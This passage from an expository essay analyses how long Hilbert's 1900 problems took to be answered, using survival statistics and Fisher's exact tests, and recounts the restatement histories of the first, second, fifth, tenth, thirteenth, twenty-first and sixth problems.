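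If a cautious grader nevertheless leaves the problem open, the estimates for the precise problems change little. The total stays at 816 problem-years because the hypothesis was open for 126 years either way. The number of strict answers falls from nine to eight, which lengthens the half-life from 63 to 71 years. The median remains 57 years because it depends only on the quicker half of the problems.

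These figures leave out partial progress, so a survival curve cannot show how close an open problem is to an answer. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that Hindustan Times calls an important stepping stone, but the full hypothesis counted as open for another six weeks, just as it had in 1901. The twin prime conjecture also has partial progress but no proof. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, reported in September on a record connected with the conjecture, which remains censored at 126 years.

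### The partly defined problems and the programmes

The choice of rule matters most for the five partly defined problems. Under the lenient rule, mathematicians have answered all five, after 8, 31, 52, 57 and 70 years, with a median of 52, which is a better record than the precise group's. Under the strict rule, they have answered only the tenth and the twenty-first, after 70 and 89 years, and the other three are still open. The results differ because an undefined term allows several exact readings, and mathematicians can settle one while another stays open, as happened with the seventh-degree equation in the thirteenth problem.

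Five problems are too few to say much more. If a grader used 1989 for the twenty-first problem under both rules, arguing that Hilbert meant the stricter kind of equation, the lenient median would rise from 52 to 57 years.

More than half of the programmes are open under both rules, so neither rule gives a median waiting time for them. The table shows the results for all three groups.

| Group and rule | Answered | Problem-years | Median wait | Rate per year | Half-life |
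|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, strict | 9 of 12 | 816 | 57 years | 1.1% | 63 years |
| Precise, lenient | 10 of 12 | 700 | 34 years | 1.4% | 49 years |
| Partly defined, strict | 2 of 5 | 537 | Not reached | 0.4% | 186 years |
| Partly defined, lenient | 5 of 5 | 218 | 52 years | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Programme, strict | 1 of 11 | 1,293 | Not reached | 0.08% | 896 years |
| Programme, lenient | 5 of 11 | 877 | Not reached | 0.6% | 122 years |

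The half-life of 896 years is too uncertain to rely on, because it extrapolates from a single answer and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 160 to about 35,000 years.

The 122-year half-life has a different defect. It assumes a constant rate, which does not fit the programmes. All five lenient answers to programmes came between 1907 and 1933, and none has come in the 93 years since. In the first 33 years the rate was 1.6 per cent a year, about the same as for precise problems. If that rate had continued, four or five of the remaining six programmes would have had a lenient answer by now. A forecast based on the half-life would therefore have predicted answers too slowly before 1933 and too quickly afterwards.

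Under the lenient rule, precise problems had no advantage at the end of 1933, when 58 per cent of them and 55 per cent of the programmes were still open. The gap between the groups under that rule arose entirely after 1933, as mathematicians answered five more precise problems and no more programmes. This may be because some programmes contained a core that mathematicians could state exactly and settle with the methods of the time, while the others did not. The dating rule may also contribute, since it assigns no date to a programme that advances in many small steps.

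### Testing the difference between the groups

With groups this small, a gap between precise problems and programmes could arise by chance. The twelve precise problems and eleven programmes can be represented by 23 cards, ten of them marked "answered" for the strict answers in the two groups together. If precision made no difference, the real division would be like shuffling the cards and dealing twelve into a "precise" pile. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that at least nine of the ten answered cards would land in that pile.

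Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The ten marks can fall on the 23 cards in C(23, 10) = 1,144,066 ways. The deals that are at least as lopsided as the real result put nine marks in the precise pile and one in the other, or all ten in the precise pile:

C(12, 9) × C(11, 1) + C(12, 10) = 2,420 + 66 = 2,486

Dividing by 1,144,066 gives about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand deals. This is a one-sided p-value, which counts only deals that favour the precise group.

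Under the lenient rule, the comparison is 10 of 12 against 5 of 11, and the same calculation gives 0.07, meaning that about 7 in 100 random deals would be at least this lopsided. This is weak evidence that precision has an effect, and it does not meet the customary threshold of 0.05.

Neither number is the probability that precision makes no difference. The test also treats the 23 cards as separate cases, although half of the precise ones come from two of Hilbert's entries, the eighth and the eighteenth. If each split entry is counted once, and as answered only when all its parts in the table are answered, the strict comparison becomes 6 of 8 against 0 of 10. The p-value is again about 0.002, so the strict result does not depend on the splitting.

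### Moving the borderline cases

A result from 23 cases could still depend on one disputed grade or date. The next table shows the test results after several changes that a reasonable grader might make.

| Change | Strict: precise against programme | p | Lenient: precise against programme | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 12, 1 of 11 | 0.002 | 10 of 12, 5 of 11 | 0.07 |
| Riemann hypothesis still open | 8 of 12, 1 of 11 | 0.007 | 9 of 12, 5 of 11 | 0.15 |
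| Continuum hypothesis only partly defined | 9 of 11, 1 of 11 | 0.001 | 9 of 11, 5 of 11 | 0.09 |
| Tenth problem precise | 10 of 13, 1 of 11 | 0.001 | 11 of 13, 5 of 11 | 0.06 |
| Eleventh problem fully answered in 1924 | 9 of 12, 2 of 11 | 0.009 | 10 of 12, 5 of 11 | 0.07 |
| Fourth problem and physics given lenient dates | 9 of 12, 1 of 11 | 0.002 | 10 of 12, 7 of 11 | 0.28 |

No change in the table lifts the strict p-value above 0.01, and none brings the lenient one below 0.05.

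The most generous grading, in the last row, accepts Aleksei Pogorelov's 1973 solution of one version of the fourth problem and the derivation of fluid equations from colliding particles that Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced in 2025. More than a quarter of random deals would then give precise problems as large an advantage under lenient grading as they actually have. The programmes also get a median wait of 73 years, but this is not much use for forecasting. It would be 120 years if the grader dated the fifteenth problem to a 2020 paper by Haibao Duan and Xuezhi Zhao instead of to van der Waerden's work in 1930.

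Regrading the tenth problem as precise raises the precise group's lenient median from 34 years to 58 but leaves its half-life at 49 years. The median rises because the fourteenth problem is now the middle one. The half-life stays the same because the tenth problem adds one answer and 70 problem-years, and the group already averaged 70 problem-years per answer. The half-life uses every wait, so it is the steadier summary here, provided the rate is roughly constant.

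Changing several grades at once can distort the comparison more, especially if the new grades are based on the outcomes. Suppose a grader treats the tenth, eleventh and twenty-first problems and the axioms of probability as precise because they have accepted solutions, and dates the eleventh's solution to 1924. The strict comparison becomes 13 of 16 against 0 of 9, with a p-value of 0.0001, and the lenient p-value drops from 0.07 to 0.01. Both comparisons look stronger only because the grader moved solved problems into the precise group.

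### Restarting the clock

Five of the precise problems have a clear starting date before 1900: sphere packing, the three conjectures about primes, and the continuum hypothesis, which Cantor posed in 1878. Counting these five from their original dates and the other seven from 1900 adds 561 problem-years and raises the strict half-life from 63 to 106 years.

The median stays at 57 years, because the six quickest answers keep their dates. However, the Kaplan–Meier curve now falls to zero at 387 years, which would absurdly mean that no problem could stay open longer. It does so because only the sphere-packing problem has been observed for that long, and Hales solved it at that point.

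The longer half-life is also misleading, because no problem on the list could have been solved during the 561 extra years. Statisticians handle this with *delayed entry*, in which each problem joins the count in 1900 at the age it had then, so Kepler's joins at age 289. If the rate of solution is constant, only the years after 1900 affect the estimate, and the half-life is again 63 years.

If the rate of resolution falls with a problem's age, 63 years may be too long a forecast for a question posed today. The old problems on the list had already gone unsolved through the years in which mathematicians settle the easier ones. The list omits those easier questions, so it provides no way to estimate how much shorter the forecast should be.

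### The circularity objection

The strict result has a more basic weakness. A programme has no stated test of completion, so we would expect specialists to rarely agree that one is closed. On this view, the comparison between 9 of 12 and 1 of 11 mostly reflects how the grader defined the groups.

In the twenty-third problem, for example, Hilbert asked mathematicians to develop the calculus of variations further, and they did so for the rest of the century, Hilbert among them. No theorem could have completed this task, because further development is always possible. Anyone could have predicted in 1900 that the problem would still be open in 2026, so its 126-year wait is not evidence of how hard the subject is.

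Removing the fourth and twenty-third problems, which are listed in the common tally as too vague ever to count as solved, tests how much of the gap comes from such extreme cases. The strict comparison becomes 9 of 12 against 1 of 9 (p = 0.006), and the lenient one becomes 10 of 12 against 5 of 9 (p = 0.18). The strict gap remains, but this answers only part of the objection, because the remaining programmes also lack a test of success.

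The axioms of probability are evidence that the result is not true purely by definition. Hilbert gave no test for a satisfactory set of axioms, yet specialists came to agree that Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 were satisfactory. Specialists can therefore agree that a problem is solved without a test set in advance, and the other ten programmes could in principle have ended the same way, though one exception in eleven is weak evidence.

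A better reply is that the objection is mostly right but doesn't make the result empty. People who plan to build on an answer need to be able to recognise it. They could do so with the Riemann hypothesis even though no human understood the proof. The Lean community blog describes how people isolated the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Nobody could run such a comparison for "develop the calculus of variations", because it provides no precise statement to compare with a theorem. If a question is too vague for anyone to recognise an answer, the people waiting for one are worse off.

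This reply holds only for the time until an agreed answer. It does not support the claim that mathematicians make less progress on vague problems, because these figures do not measure progress. It also does not show that Hilbert would have got results faster by stating his programmes exactly in 1900, since the right exact statement may have depended on mathematics that did not exist yet.

The lenient rule avoids some of the circularity, because a programme can count as answered once mathematicians have settled it under an accepted reading. But mathematicians are more likely to adopt a reading they can make progress on, so the accepted reading may be the part of the programme that turned out to be solvable. Goldbach's conjecture is too precise to allow such a choice. The strict rule therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of precise problems over programmes, and the lenient rule probably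 understates it.

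## Problems answered only after being restated

Hilbert's tenth problem took 70 years to answer, but for the first 36 nobody could have stated the correct answer exactly. A single waiting time doesn't show this, so it helps to split the wait at the year in which mathematicians accepted an exact version of the problem, called a *restatement*. The *time to definition* runs from 1900 to that year, and the *time to answer* runs from that year to the restatement's proof or refutation.

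The split applies to the five partly defined problems and to the first problem, the continuum hypothesis. Its wording was exact in 1900, but nobody had yet written down axioms from which to prove or refute it.

### The tenth problem

Hilbert asked his readers to devise a process that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. He did not ask whether such a process exists. In *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, Koymans and Pagano (2026) connect this request with his wider hope of mechanizing all of mathematics. Mathematicians could not prove that no such process exists until they had a description of everything that counts as a process.

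Church and Turing each defined "process" precisely in 1936. Church used a formal calculus of functions, and Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions. Turing also showed that the two definitions cover the same procedures, which is one reason mathematicians accept either. The restated problem asks whether some Turing machine can take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and output "yes" if the equation has a whole-number solution and "no" if it does not.

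Turing's definition describes each machine by a table of instructions. Because the table is a finite text, one can number all the machines and give one machine's number to another as input. Turing used this to prove that no machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. That gave mathematicians a first question that no process can settle. They still had to show that polynomial equations can express a question of this kind.

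The link between programs and equations is the *Diophantine set*. A set S of whole numbers is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients such that

a belongs to S exactly when P(a, y₁, …, yₘ) = 0 for some whole numbers y₁, …, yₘ

The even numbers are a Diophantine set because a is even exactly when a − 2y = 0 has an integer solution y. The non-negative integers are also Diophantine, using the equation a − y₁² − y₂² − y₃² − y₄² = 0, because Lagrange proved that each of them is a sum of four squares.

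A program can list any Diophantine set by trying all combinations of values and printing each a that works. Martin Davis conjectured in 1953 that, conversely, every set a program can list is Diophantine. If he was right, Hilbert's process could not exist.

Numbering all the polynomials puts the Diophantine sets in a list D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. Let U be the set of numbers n that belong to Dₙ. A program can list U, so by Davis's conjecture U has a polynomial of its own. If Hilbert's process existed, applying it to that polynomial would decide whether any given number belongs to U. A program could then also list the numbers *not* in U, so these would form a Diophantine set too, say Dₖ. By the definition of U, k is in U exactly when it is in Dₖ. But Dₖ consists of the numbers outside U, so k would be in U exactly when it is not. This is a contradiction, so the process cannot exist.

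The difficulty in proving Davis's conjecture was exponentiation. Julia Robinson showed in 1952 that a polynomial equation could express the relation x = y^z, given a single Diophantine relation between two numbers u and v in which v grows roughly exponentially with u. In 1961, Davis, Hilary Putnam and Robinson proved the conjecture for equations in which unknowns may also appear as exponents. A proof for polynomial equations then required only a relation of the kind Robinson had described. According to Koymans and Pagano, her hypothesis that such a relation exists stayed open for 20 years, and many mathematicians doubted it.

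Matiyasevich found one in 1970, in which v is the Fibonacci number in position 2u. Later versions of his proof use the equation x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1. For a = 2 this is x² − 3y² = 1, and its positive solutions have the y-values

1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2911, 10864, …

Each is about 3.7 times the one before, so even a quadratic equation can have solutions that grow exponentially. The hard part is using polynomials to express a solution's position in the sequence, which plays the role of the exponent. Divisibility makes this possible. If k is a y-value and k² divides the y-value in position n, then k divides n. In the example, 4² = 16 divides none of the first seven values but does divide the eighth, 10864, and 4 divides 8. Divisibility is a polynomial condition because "c divides b" means that b = ct for some whole number t. Matiyasevich combined such conditions to tie each value to its position.

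It therefore took 36 years to define what counts as a process and another 34 to prove that no process solves the tenth problem. The dates used here, 1936 and 1970, could each move by a year. Koymans and Pagano give 1937 for Turing's work, and *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024) puts Matiyasevich's step in 1969, although Davis heard of it only in February 1970. The proof is not in doubt, and *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a version verified by a proof-checking program.

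The number theory in Matiyasevich's step is elementary, and mathematicians had studied equations like x² − 3y² = 1 for centuries. A number theorist in 1910 might have found Robinson's relation but would have had no reason to look for it, because the proof that needed it depended on the 1936 definition of computability.

The negative answer rules out a single process for all equations, but specialists widely believe that one exists for equations in two unknowns. The answer also does not carry over automatically to other kinds of solution. Koymans and Pagano proved in 2024 that no process exists for any infinite number system that can be built from finitely many elements by addition and multiplication. The fractions cannot be built this way, and in February 2026 Koymans and Pagano called the question for fractions "wide open". Hilbert asked only about whole numbers, so this does not affect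 the date of the answer.

### Fixing the axioms and the methods of proof

The first problem is whether any infinite set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Hilbert required solutions to start from exactly formulated hypotheses, so this problem needed axioms for sets.

The standard axioms of set theory came out of a dispute over the second part of Hilbert's first problem, which asked whether the real numbers can be rearranged so that every nonempty subset has a first member. Zermelo proved in 1904 that they can, but he assumed that one can always choose one element from each of infinitely many nonempty sets at once. Several mathematicians objected, and Zermelo published his axioms in 1908 partly to show exactly what the proof used. Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem filled gaps in the axioms in 1922.

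Mathematicians could now ask whether the axioms settle the continuum hypothesis. Gödel showed in 1940 that the axioms cannot refute it. He started from any universe of sets that obeys the axioms and kept only the sets that can be defined step by step from earlier ones. This smaller universe still obeys the axioms, and the continuum hypothesis holds in it. Cohen showed in 1963 that the axioms cannot prove the hypothesis either. He added many new real numbers to a universe, choosing them so that different infinite sizes stayed different. The enlarged universe contains sets of intermediate size, so the continuum hypothesis fails there. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

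Gödel and Cohen proved that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Whether this answers Hilbert depends on what one thinks he asked. He accepted proofs of impossibility as solutions, but his question was about the real numbers rather than the axioms. Gödel himself argued in 1947 that such a result would only show that the axioms are incomplete, and that mathematicians should look for better ones. Set theorists still disagree about this, so the problem has a lenient date but no strict one.

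In the second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof by a "direct method" that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to contradictory results. He did not say which methods were direct. The restriction on methods matters because a consistency proof that relies on stronger assumptions than arithmetic itself does little to reassure anyone who doubts arithmetic. In the 1920s he specified what he called finitary methods, which deal only with concrete finite strings of symbols, but he never defined exactly which methods counted as finitary.

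Gödel's 1931 theorem was a severe blow to Hilbert's plan to prove arithmetic consistent by finitary methods. Gödel numbered the formulas of arithmetic, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then built a sentence G that is true exactly when arithmetic contains no proof of G. If arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove G. That last step can itself be proved within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if arithmetic is consistent, then G". A proof of consistency within arithmetic would therefore give a proof of G, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. Every known finitary method can be carried out within arithmetic, so none of them can give the proof Hilbert wanted. In principle, somebody might still find a finitary method that goes beyond arithmetic, but nobody has a clear idea of what it would look like.

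Gentzen nevertheless proved in 1936 that the arithmetic of whole numbers is consistent. He gave every formal proof a label from an ordered system that extends beyond the whole numbers, then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller label. No sequence of these labels can decrease forever, so no proof of a contradiction exists. Arithmetic itself cannot prove that the labels can't decrease forever, as expected from Gödel's theorem.

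Most logicians find Gentzen's proof convincing, but it is not finitary in Hilbert's sense. It also deals only with whole numbers, while Hilbert's 1900 axioms include one of continuity and describe the real numbers. The answer to the problem is therefore "no" under one set of permitted methods and "yes" under another, but only for the smaller system.

In all three problems, including the tenth, the restatement allowed mathematicians to prove that something cannot be done. Hilbert expected positive answers, so without the later definitions people might have kept looking for them indefinitely.

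### One question with several answers

The fifth problem concerns continuous groups, such as the rotations of a sphere, where one can vary a rotation gradually and combine any two into a third. Sophus Lie had developed the theory of such groups by assuming that the functions describing them are differentiable. Hilbert asked how far the theory works without this assumption. His question has no yes-or-no answer, so mathematicians had to choose a more precise version of it.

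*The Hilbert-Smith Conjecture* traces how mathematicians restated Hilbert's fifth problem. In 1933 John von Neumann showed that one cannot drop the assumption of differentiability altogether, but proved that an important class of groups satisfies it automatically. Lev Pontryagin did the same for commutative groups in 1939. Their results suggested a narrower question, whether a group must be a Lie group, meaning one to which Lie's differentiable theory applies, if its multiplication is continuous and it looks like ordinary space of some dimension near each element. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin proved in 1952 that it must.

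The proof by Gleason, Montgomery and Zippin relies on a property involving small subgroups. Repeating a very small rotation of a circle eventually produces a large one, so the only group of rotations that stays close to the starting position is the one containing only "no rotation". All Lie groups have this property. Gleason's work showed that a group with this property is a Lie group if it also meets a mild finiteness condition called local compactness, and Montgomery and Zippin showed that groups which look locally like ordinary space have the property.

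This settles the question for groups considered on their own. But the title of Hilbert's entry refers to groups of *transformations*, which move the points of a space. The corresponding question, known as the Hilbert–Smith conjecture, is whether a locally compact group must be a Lie group if it acts on a connected manifold (a space that looks like ordinary space near every point) and every element except the identity moves some point. *Totally disconnected groups (not) acting on two-manifolds* (2018) points out that this question includes the narrower one, because every group acts on itself by multiplication.

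*Actions of lattices in p-adic and S-arithmetic groups on manifolds* (2026) explains that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that the p-adic integers cannot act on a manifold in this way. For a prime p, these are numbers written in base p whose digits may continue forever to the left, and two of them are close together if many of their last digits agree. The multiples of a high power of p form a subgroup close to zero, so the p-adic integers have arbitrarily small subgroups and are not a Lie group. Montgomery and Zippin proved the conjecture in one and two dimensions, and John Pardon proved it in three in 2013, as *A symplectic Hilbert-Smith conjecture* (2024) reports.

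An OpenAI preprint of 23 September 2026 claims to prove the conjecture in every finite dimension. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the company's October release, marks the result as "not formalized", meaning that no proof-checking program has confirmed it. *Discontinuous actions of rational special linear groups on manifolds* (2026) cites the preprint, but this doesn't verify the proof, and in late November the commonly repeated tally of Hilbert's problems still listed the conjecture as unresolved. The strict entry for the fifth problem therefore stays open. If specialists accept the proof and agree that it closes the problem, the strict date will be 2026. Three of the five partly defined problems would then count as resolved under the strict standard, up from two, and the group's strict half-life would fall from 186 to 124 years.

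The twenty-first problem also split into several questions, but mathematicians did not learn until 1989, 81 years after the first published solution, that two of them had different answers. The problem concerns linear differential equations whose coefficients become infinite at certain *singular points*. Following a solution once around such a point may change it. For example, the equation y′ = y/(2z) has the solution √z, which becomes −√z after one trip around zero. Together these changes form the equation's *monodromy group*. Hilbert asked for a proof that, for any given singular points and monodromy group, there is an equation "of the Fuchsian class" that has them.

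*On the origins of Riemann-Hilbert problems in mathematics* (Bothner, 2020) distinguishes three readings of Hilbert's twenty-first problem. If Hilbert meant a single equation, the answer is no, because a single equation has too few adjustable coefficients to produce every monodromy group. Mathematicians knew this at the time of the congress, so he probably meant a system of equations. The other two readings both concern systems, but they place different conditions on the singular points. A singular point at zero is *regular* if the solutions grow no faster than some power of 1/z near it, and *Fuchsian* if the coefficients grow no faster than 1/z itself.

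Lazarus Fuchs had proved in 1868 that for single equations the two conditions amount to the same thing. For systems they do not, as a small example shows:

u′ = −v/z², v′ = 0

The solutions are v = c and u = c/z + d, with constants c and d. They grow no faster than 1/z, so the singular point is regular. But the coefficient −1/z² grows faster than 1/z, so the point is not Fuchsian.

Josip Plemelj published a positive solution in 1908. He drew a curve through the singular points and used the new theory of integral equations to find functions that jump across it in a prescribed way. Mathematicians believed he had settled the Fuchsian reading until several of them found a gap in his proof in the early 1980s. According to *HMS symmetries and hypergeometric systems* (2022), his argument produces a system that is Fuchsian at every singular point except one, where it is only regular. Andrei Bolibrukh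 then constructed a counterexample, which Bothner dates to 1989, with four singular points and a system of three equations. The answer is therefore yes for regular systems but no for Fuchsian ones.

Under the strict rule, a table of Hilbert's problems compiled in 1950 would have listed the 21st as "yes, 1908", and specialists would have agreed. The rule failed because specialists had not noticed that the restated problem was still ambiguous. After Bolibrukh's work, the question became which monodromy groups come from Fuchsian systems. *The Deligne-Simpson problem* reports one general answer, that a group does if the prescribed changes do not map any smaller family of solutions to itself.

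### Continuous or algebraic functions

The thirteenth problem grew out of nomography, the craft of solving equations with printed charts. A chart of curves can show a function of two variables, and by reading a result off one chart and entering it into the next, one can calculate some functions of three or more. The general equation of the seventh degree reduces to

f⁷ + xf³ + yf² + zf + 1 = 0

so its solution f depends on three quantities, x, y and z. Hilbert thought it probable that no finite chain of functions of two variables gives this solution, and asked for a proof that it is impossible "with the help of any continuous functions of only two arguments".

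He was wrong about continuous functions. Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that functions of three variables are enough to build all continuous functions of more variables. Arnold, his student, reduced three to two in 1957, which contradicted Hilbert's expectation. Later that year Kolmogorov proved that functions of *one* variable are enough, together with addition. Multiplication gives an idea of how this can work:

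xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

The right-hand side uses only squaring, halving and changing sign, which are functions of one variable, along with sums. Kolmogorov's theorem extends this to every continuous function of any number of variables on a bounded range. For three variables it takes the form

f(x, y, z) = Σ Φᵢ(aᵢ(x) + bᵢ(y) + cᵢ(z))

with seven terms in the sum.

The functions in this formula can be extremely jagged. Anatoliy Vitushkin had already proved in 1954 that some smooth functions of three variables are not compositions of equally smooth functions of two. The answer therefore depends on which functions one allows.

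Hilbert's thirteenth problem remains open for *algebraic* functions, such as the square root, which are defined by polynomial equations. *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* (2020) credits Richard Brauer with the first rigorous definition, in 1975, of an equation's *resolvent degree*, the smallest number d for which algebraic functions of at most d variables are enough to solve it. The algebraic version of Hilbert's conjecture is that the general equation of the seventh degree has resolvent degree 3. Mathematicians are far from a proof, and *Comments on J. F. Ritt's book "Integration in Finite Terms"* (2019) lists as open even the problem of finding one algebraic function of two variables that algebraic functions of one variable cannot express. Askold Khovanskii proved around 1970 that such functions exist if division is forbidden, but Hilbert allowed it.

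### Real problem or substitute

If the restated problem is only a substitute, the date it was answered is not the date Hilbert's original was answered. The thirteenth problem is the best test of this objection because its text supports both the view that the restatement is a substitute and the view that it is what Hilbert meant.

The first argument for the continuous version is that Hilbert used the word "continuous" in the sentence stating what he wanted proved. The word also fits the problem's origin, because the curves on a chart need not come from a polynomial. On this view, Hilbert made a definite conjecture, Kolmogorov and Arnold refuted it, and the algebraic version is a new question. *Braids, conformal module and entropy* (2014) quotes a 1970s volume on Hilbert's problems that treats the algebraic version this way and calls it "equally fundamental, and perhaps more interesting".

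The same entry also contains evidence on the other side. Just after asking for the proof, Hilbert added that he had found analytic functions of three variables that no finite chain of functions of two variables can produce. Kolmogorov's theorem contradicts this claim for continuous functions, at least on a bounded range, so Hilbert must have been mistaken or have had a narrower class in mind. The surrounding discussion is also largely about radicals and algebraic transformations of equations. When he returned to the subject in 1927, in a paper on the equation of the ninth degree, he used algebraic functions. This suggests that he had meant these all along, although a paper written 27 years later is imperfect evidence of his intent in 1900.

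Another reason to suspect that a substitute problem was solved is that the answer does not use the seventh-degree equation. Kolmogorov's theorem holds for every continuous function of three variables, so it gives no specific information about this one. Nor does it apply directly, because the equation has seven solutions, which can change places as x, y and z vary. *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* notes that the problem must be read as concerning a single continuous piece of one solution. *On Hilbert's 13th Problem* (2009) raises a smaller objection, that Kolmogorov covered only bounded ranges while Hilbert's variables run over all real or complex numbers, and extends the theorem to all real values. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) credits Kolmogorov and Arnold with resolving "a variant" of the problem.

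After the substitution, few people worked on the version of the problem that Hilbert probably cared about more, because they believed the problem was solved. *Tschirnhaus transformations after Hilbert* reports that work on all forms of the problem largely collapsed after 1957, although Arnold spent four decades trying to draw attention to what was still open.

On balance, Hilbert wrote down the continuous version of the thirteenth problem but probably wanted the algebraic version solved. Mathematicians who made the problem's terms exact in different ways ended up with different questions, and the answer to the continuous one does not depend on the equation that Hilbert named. Restating the tenth problem caused neither difficulty. Church and Turing started from different ideas but arrived at equivalent definitions of an algorithm, and nobody has since proposed a process that a Turing machine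 cannot carry out. Their definition also left Hilbert's equations unchanged.

### The two waits

Readings with different answers or dates have separate rows in the table. A plus sign marks a reading that was still open in December 2026.

| Problem and reading | Exact version | Years to definition | Years to answer | Is the date of definition a judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whether the axioms settle the continuum hypothesis | 1908 | 8 | 55 | Yes. The fuller axioms of 1922 give 22 and 41, and Hilbert's own wording gives 0 and 63 |
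| 2, consistency of arithmetic by finitary methods | 1922 | 22 | 9 | Yes. Hilbert began to set out these methods in 1922 but never fixed their limits. Treating Gödel's paper as the first exact version gives 31 and 0 |
| 5, groups on their own | 1939 | 39 | 13 | Yes. Von Neumann's work of 1933 gives 33 and 19 |
| 5, groups of transformations | 1941 | 41 | 85+ | Slightly. The date is that of a paper by Paul Smith |
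| 10, whole-number solutions | 1936 | 36 | 34 | Hardly. The alternative is 1937 |
| 13, continuous functions | 1900 | 0 | 57 | Yes. The wording is Hilbert's, but he may have meant algebraic functions |
| 13, algebraic functions | 1975 | 75 | 51+ | Yes. Mathematicians worked on the question long before Brauer defined its terms |
| 21, regular systems | 1908 | 8 | 0 | Yes. Plemelj stated and solved this version together |
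| 21, Fuchsian systems | 1908 | 8 | 81 | Yes. Dating it from the discovery of the gap, in 1983, gives 83 and 6 |

Even after the problems in the table were stated precisely, the median time to answer was 55 years by the Kaplan–Meier method, close to the strict median of 57 for problems that were precise from the start. The 55-year figure depends on the judgments in the last column. Using the latest listed definition dates lowers it to 33 years, and using the earliest raises it to 57. The nine rows also come from only six problems, so they carry less information than nine separate cases would.

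The median time to definition is 22 years, but this is a poor forecast for a vague question because the table includes only problems for which mathematicians eventually agreed on at least one exact version. They have never agreed on one for several of Hilbert's programmes.

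## The sixth problem, axiomatizing physics

Mathematicians have never agreed on an exact statement of the whole sixth problem. Between 1932 and 2000 they stated several parts of it exactly, and some of those parts now have answers. How long the problem took therefore depends on which part one counts.

### What Hilbert had in mind

Hilbert's model for the task was his 1899 book on the foundations of geometry. In it he listed the assumptions about points, lines and planes that Euclid's theorems need. To show that an assumption did not follow from the others, he built an artificial geometry in which it failed and all the others held. A physicist could use the same method to find out which laws of mechanics are independent and which follow from others.

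In *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, the historian Leo Corry describes the problem as a "programmatic call" and traces it to Hilbert's idea of what axioms are for. He argues that it was not a wish to turn physics into pure logic. Hilbert counted geometry among the empirical sciences, close to other branches of physics. Corry's earlier *David Hilbert and the Axiomatization of Physics (1894-1905)* examines the analogies Hilbert drew between geometry and physics.

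According to Corry's *On the origins of Hilbert's sixth problem* (2006), the sixth problem is the only one on the list that occupied Hilbert continually over a very long period, from at least 1894 to 1932. In 1905 he lectured on axioms for thermodynamics, electrodynamics and insurance mathematics, and he later took up the kinetic theory of gases, general relativity and quantum mechanics.

Hilbert kept adding sciences as physics changed, which supports a broad reading of the sixth problem. But in 1900 he gave priority to probability and mechanics, and he singled out the limiting processes "which lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". Anyone dating an answer to the problem has to choose between the broad reading and these narrower tasks.

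### Axioms for probability

In 1900 probability had many formulas but no agreed foundation. Joseph Bertrand had shown the difficulty in 1889 by asking for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Joining two random points on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it perpendicular to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. Each calculation is correct, but nobody could say which one answered the question.

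Kolmogorov removed the ambiguity in a short book of 1933. He starts with a set Ω of all possible outcomes and a collection of events, each of which is a subset of Ω. In modern form, a probability is any function P on the events that satisfies three conditions:

P(A) ≥ 0

P(Ω) = 1

P(A₁ or A₂ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … if no two of the events can happen together

The sum may have infinitely many terms. For example, the chance that a fair coin ever lands heads is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Bertrand's three calculations each use a different function P, so they answer different questions.

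Kolmogorov's axioms leave open whether a probability is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief. That probably helped them gain acceptance, since people who disagreed about the meaning could use the same rules. Richard von Mises had tried in 1919 to define probability as a frequency in an infinite random sequence, but had trouble defining "random". Kolmogorov relied on Henri Lebesgue's 1902 theory of measure, so part of the 33-year delay was a wait for a tool that did not exist in 1900.

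Hilbert also hoped that work on the axioms would come with a rigorous treatment of averages in the kinetic theory of gases. Kolmogorov's axioms supply the language for such a treatment, but mathematicians took much longer to develop the treatment itself. Specialists nevertheless regard the request for axioms as settled, so 1933 remains the strict date.

### Quantum mechanics and quantum fields

Max Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900, four months after Hilbert's lecture. By 1926 physicists had two successful theories of the atom that looked nothing alike. Werner Heisenberg's used infinite tables of numbers, and Erwin Schrödinger's used waves. Hilbert lectured on quantum mechanics that winter and worked on its foundations with von Neumann, who completed that work in a 1932 book.

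Von Neumann described the state of a system by a vector of length 1 in what he called a Hilbert space, a space that has lengths and angles and may have infinitely many dimensions. Each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator on that space, and the operator and the state together determine the probability of each result. For example, measuring an electron's spin along a chosen direction has two possible results. The spin state is a pair of complex numbers (a, b) with |a|² + |b|² = 1, and the two results have probabilities |a|² and |b|². Von Neumann also proved that, for finitely many particles, essentially only one set of operators satisfies the standard relations between position and momentum, so Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's theories are the same theory.

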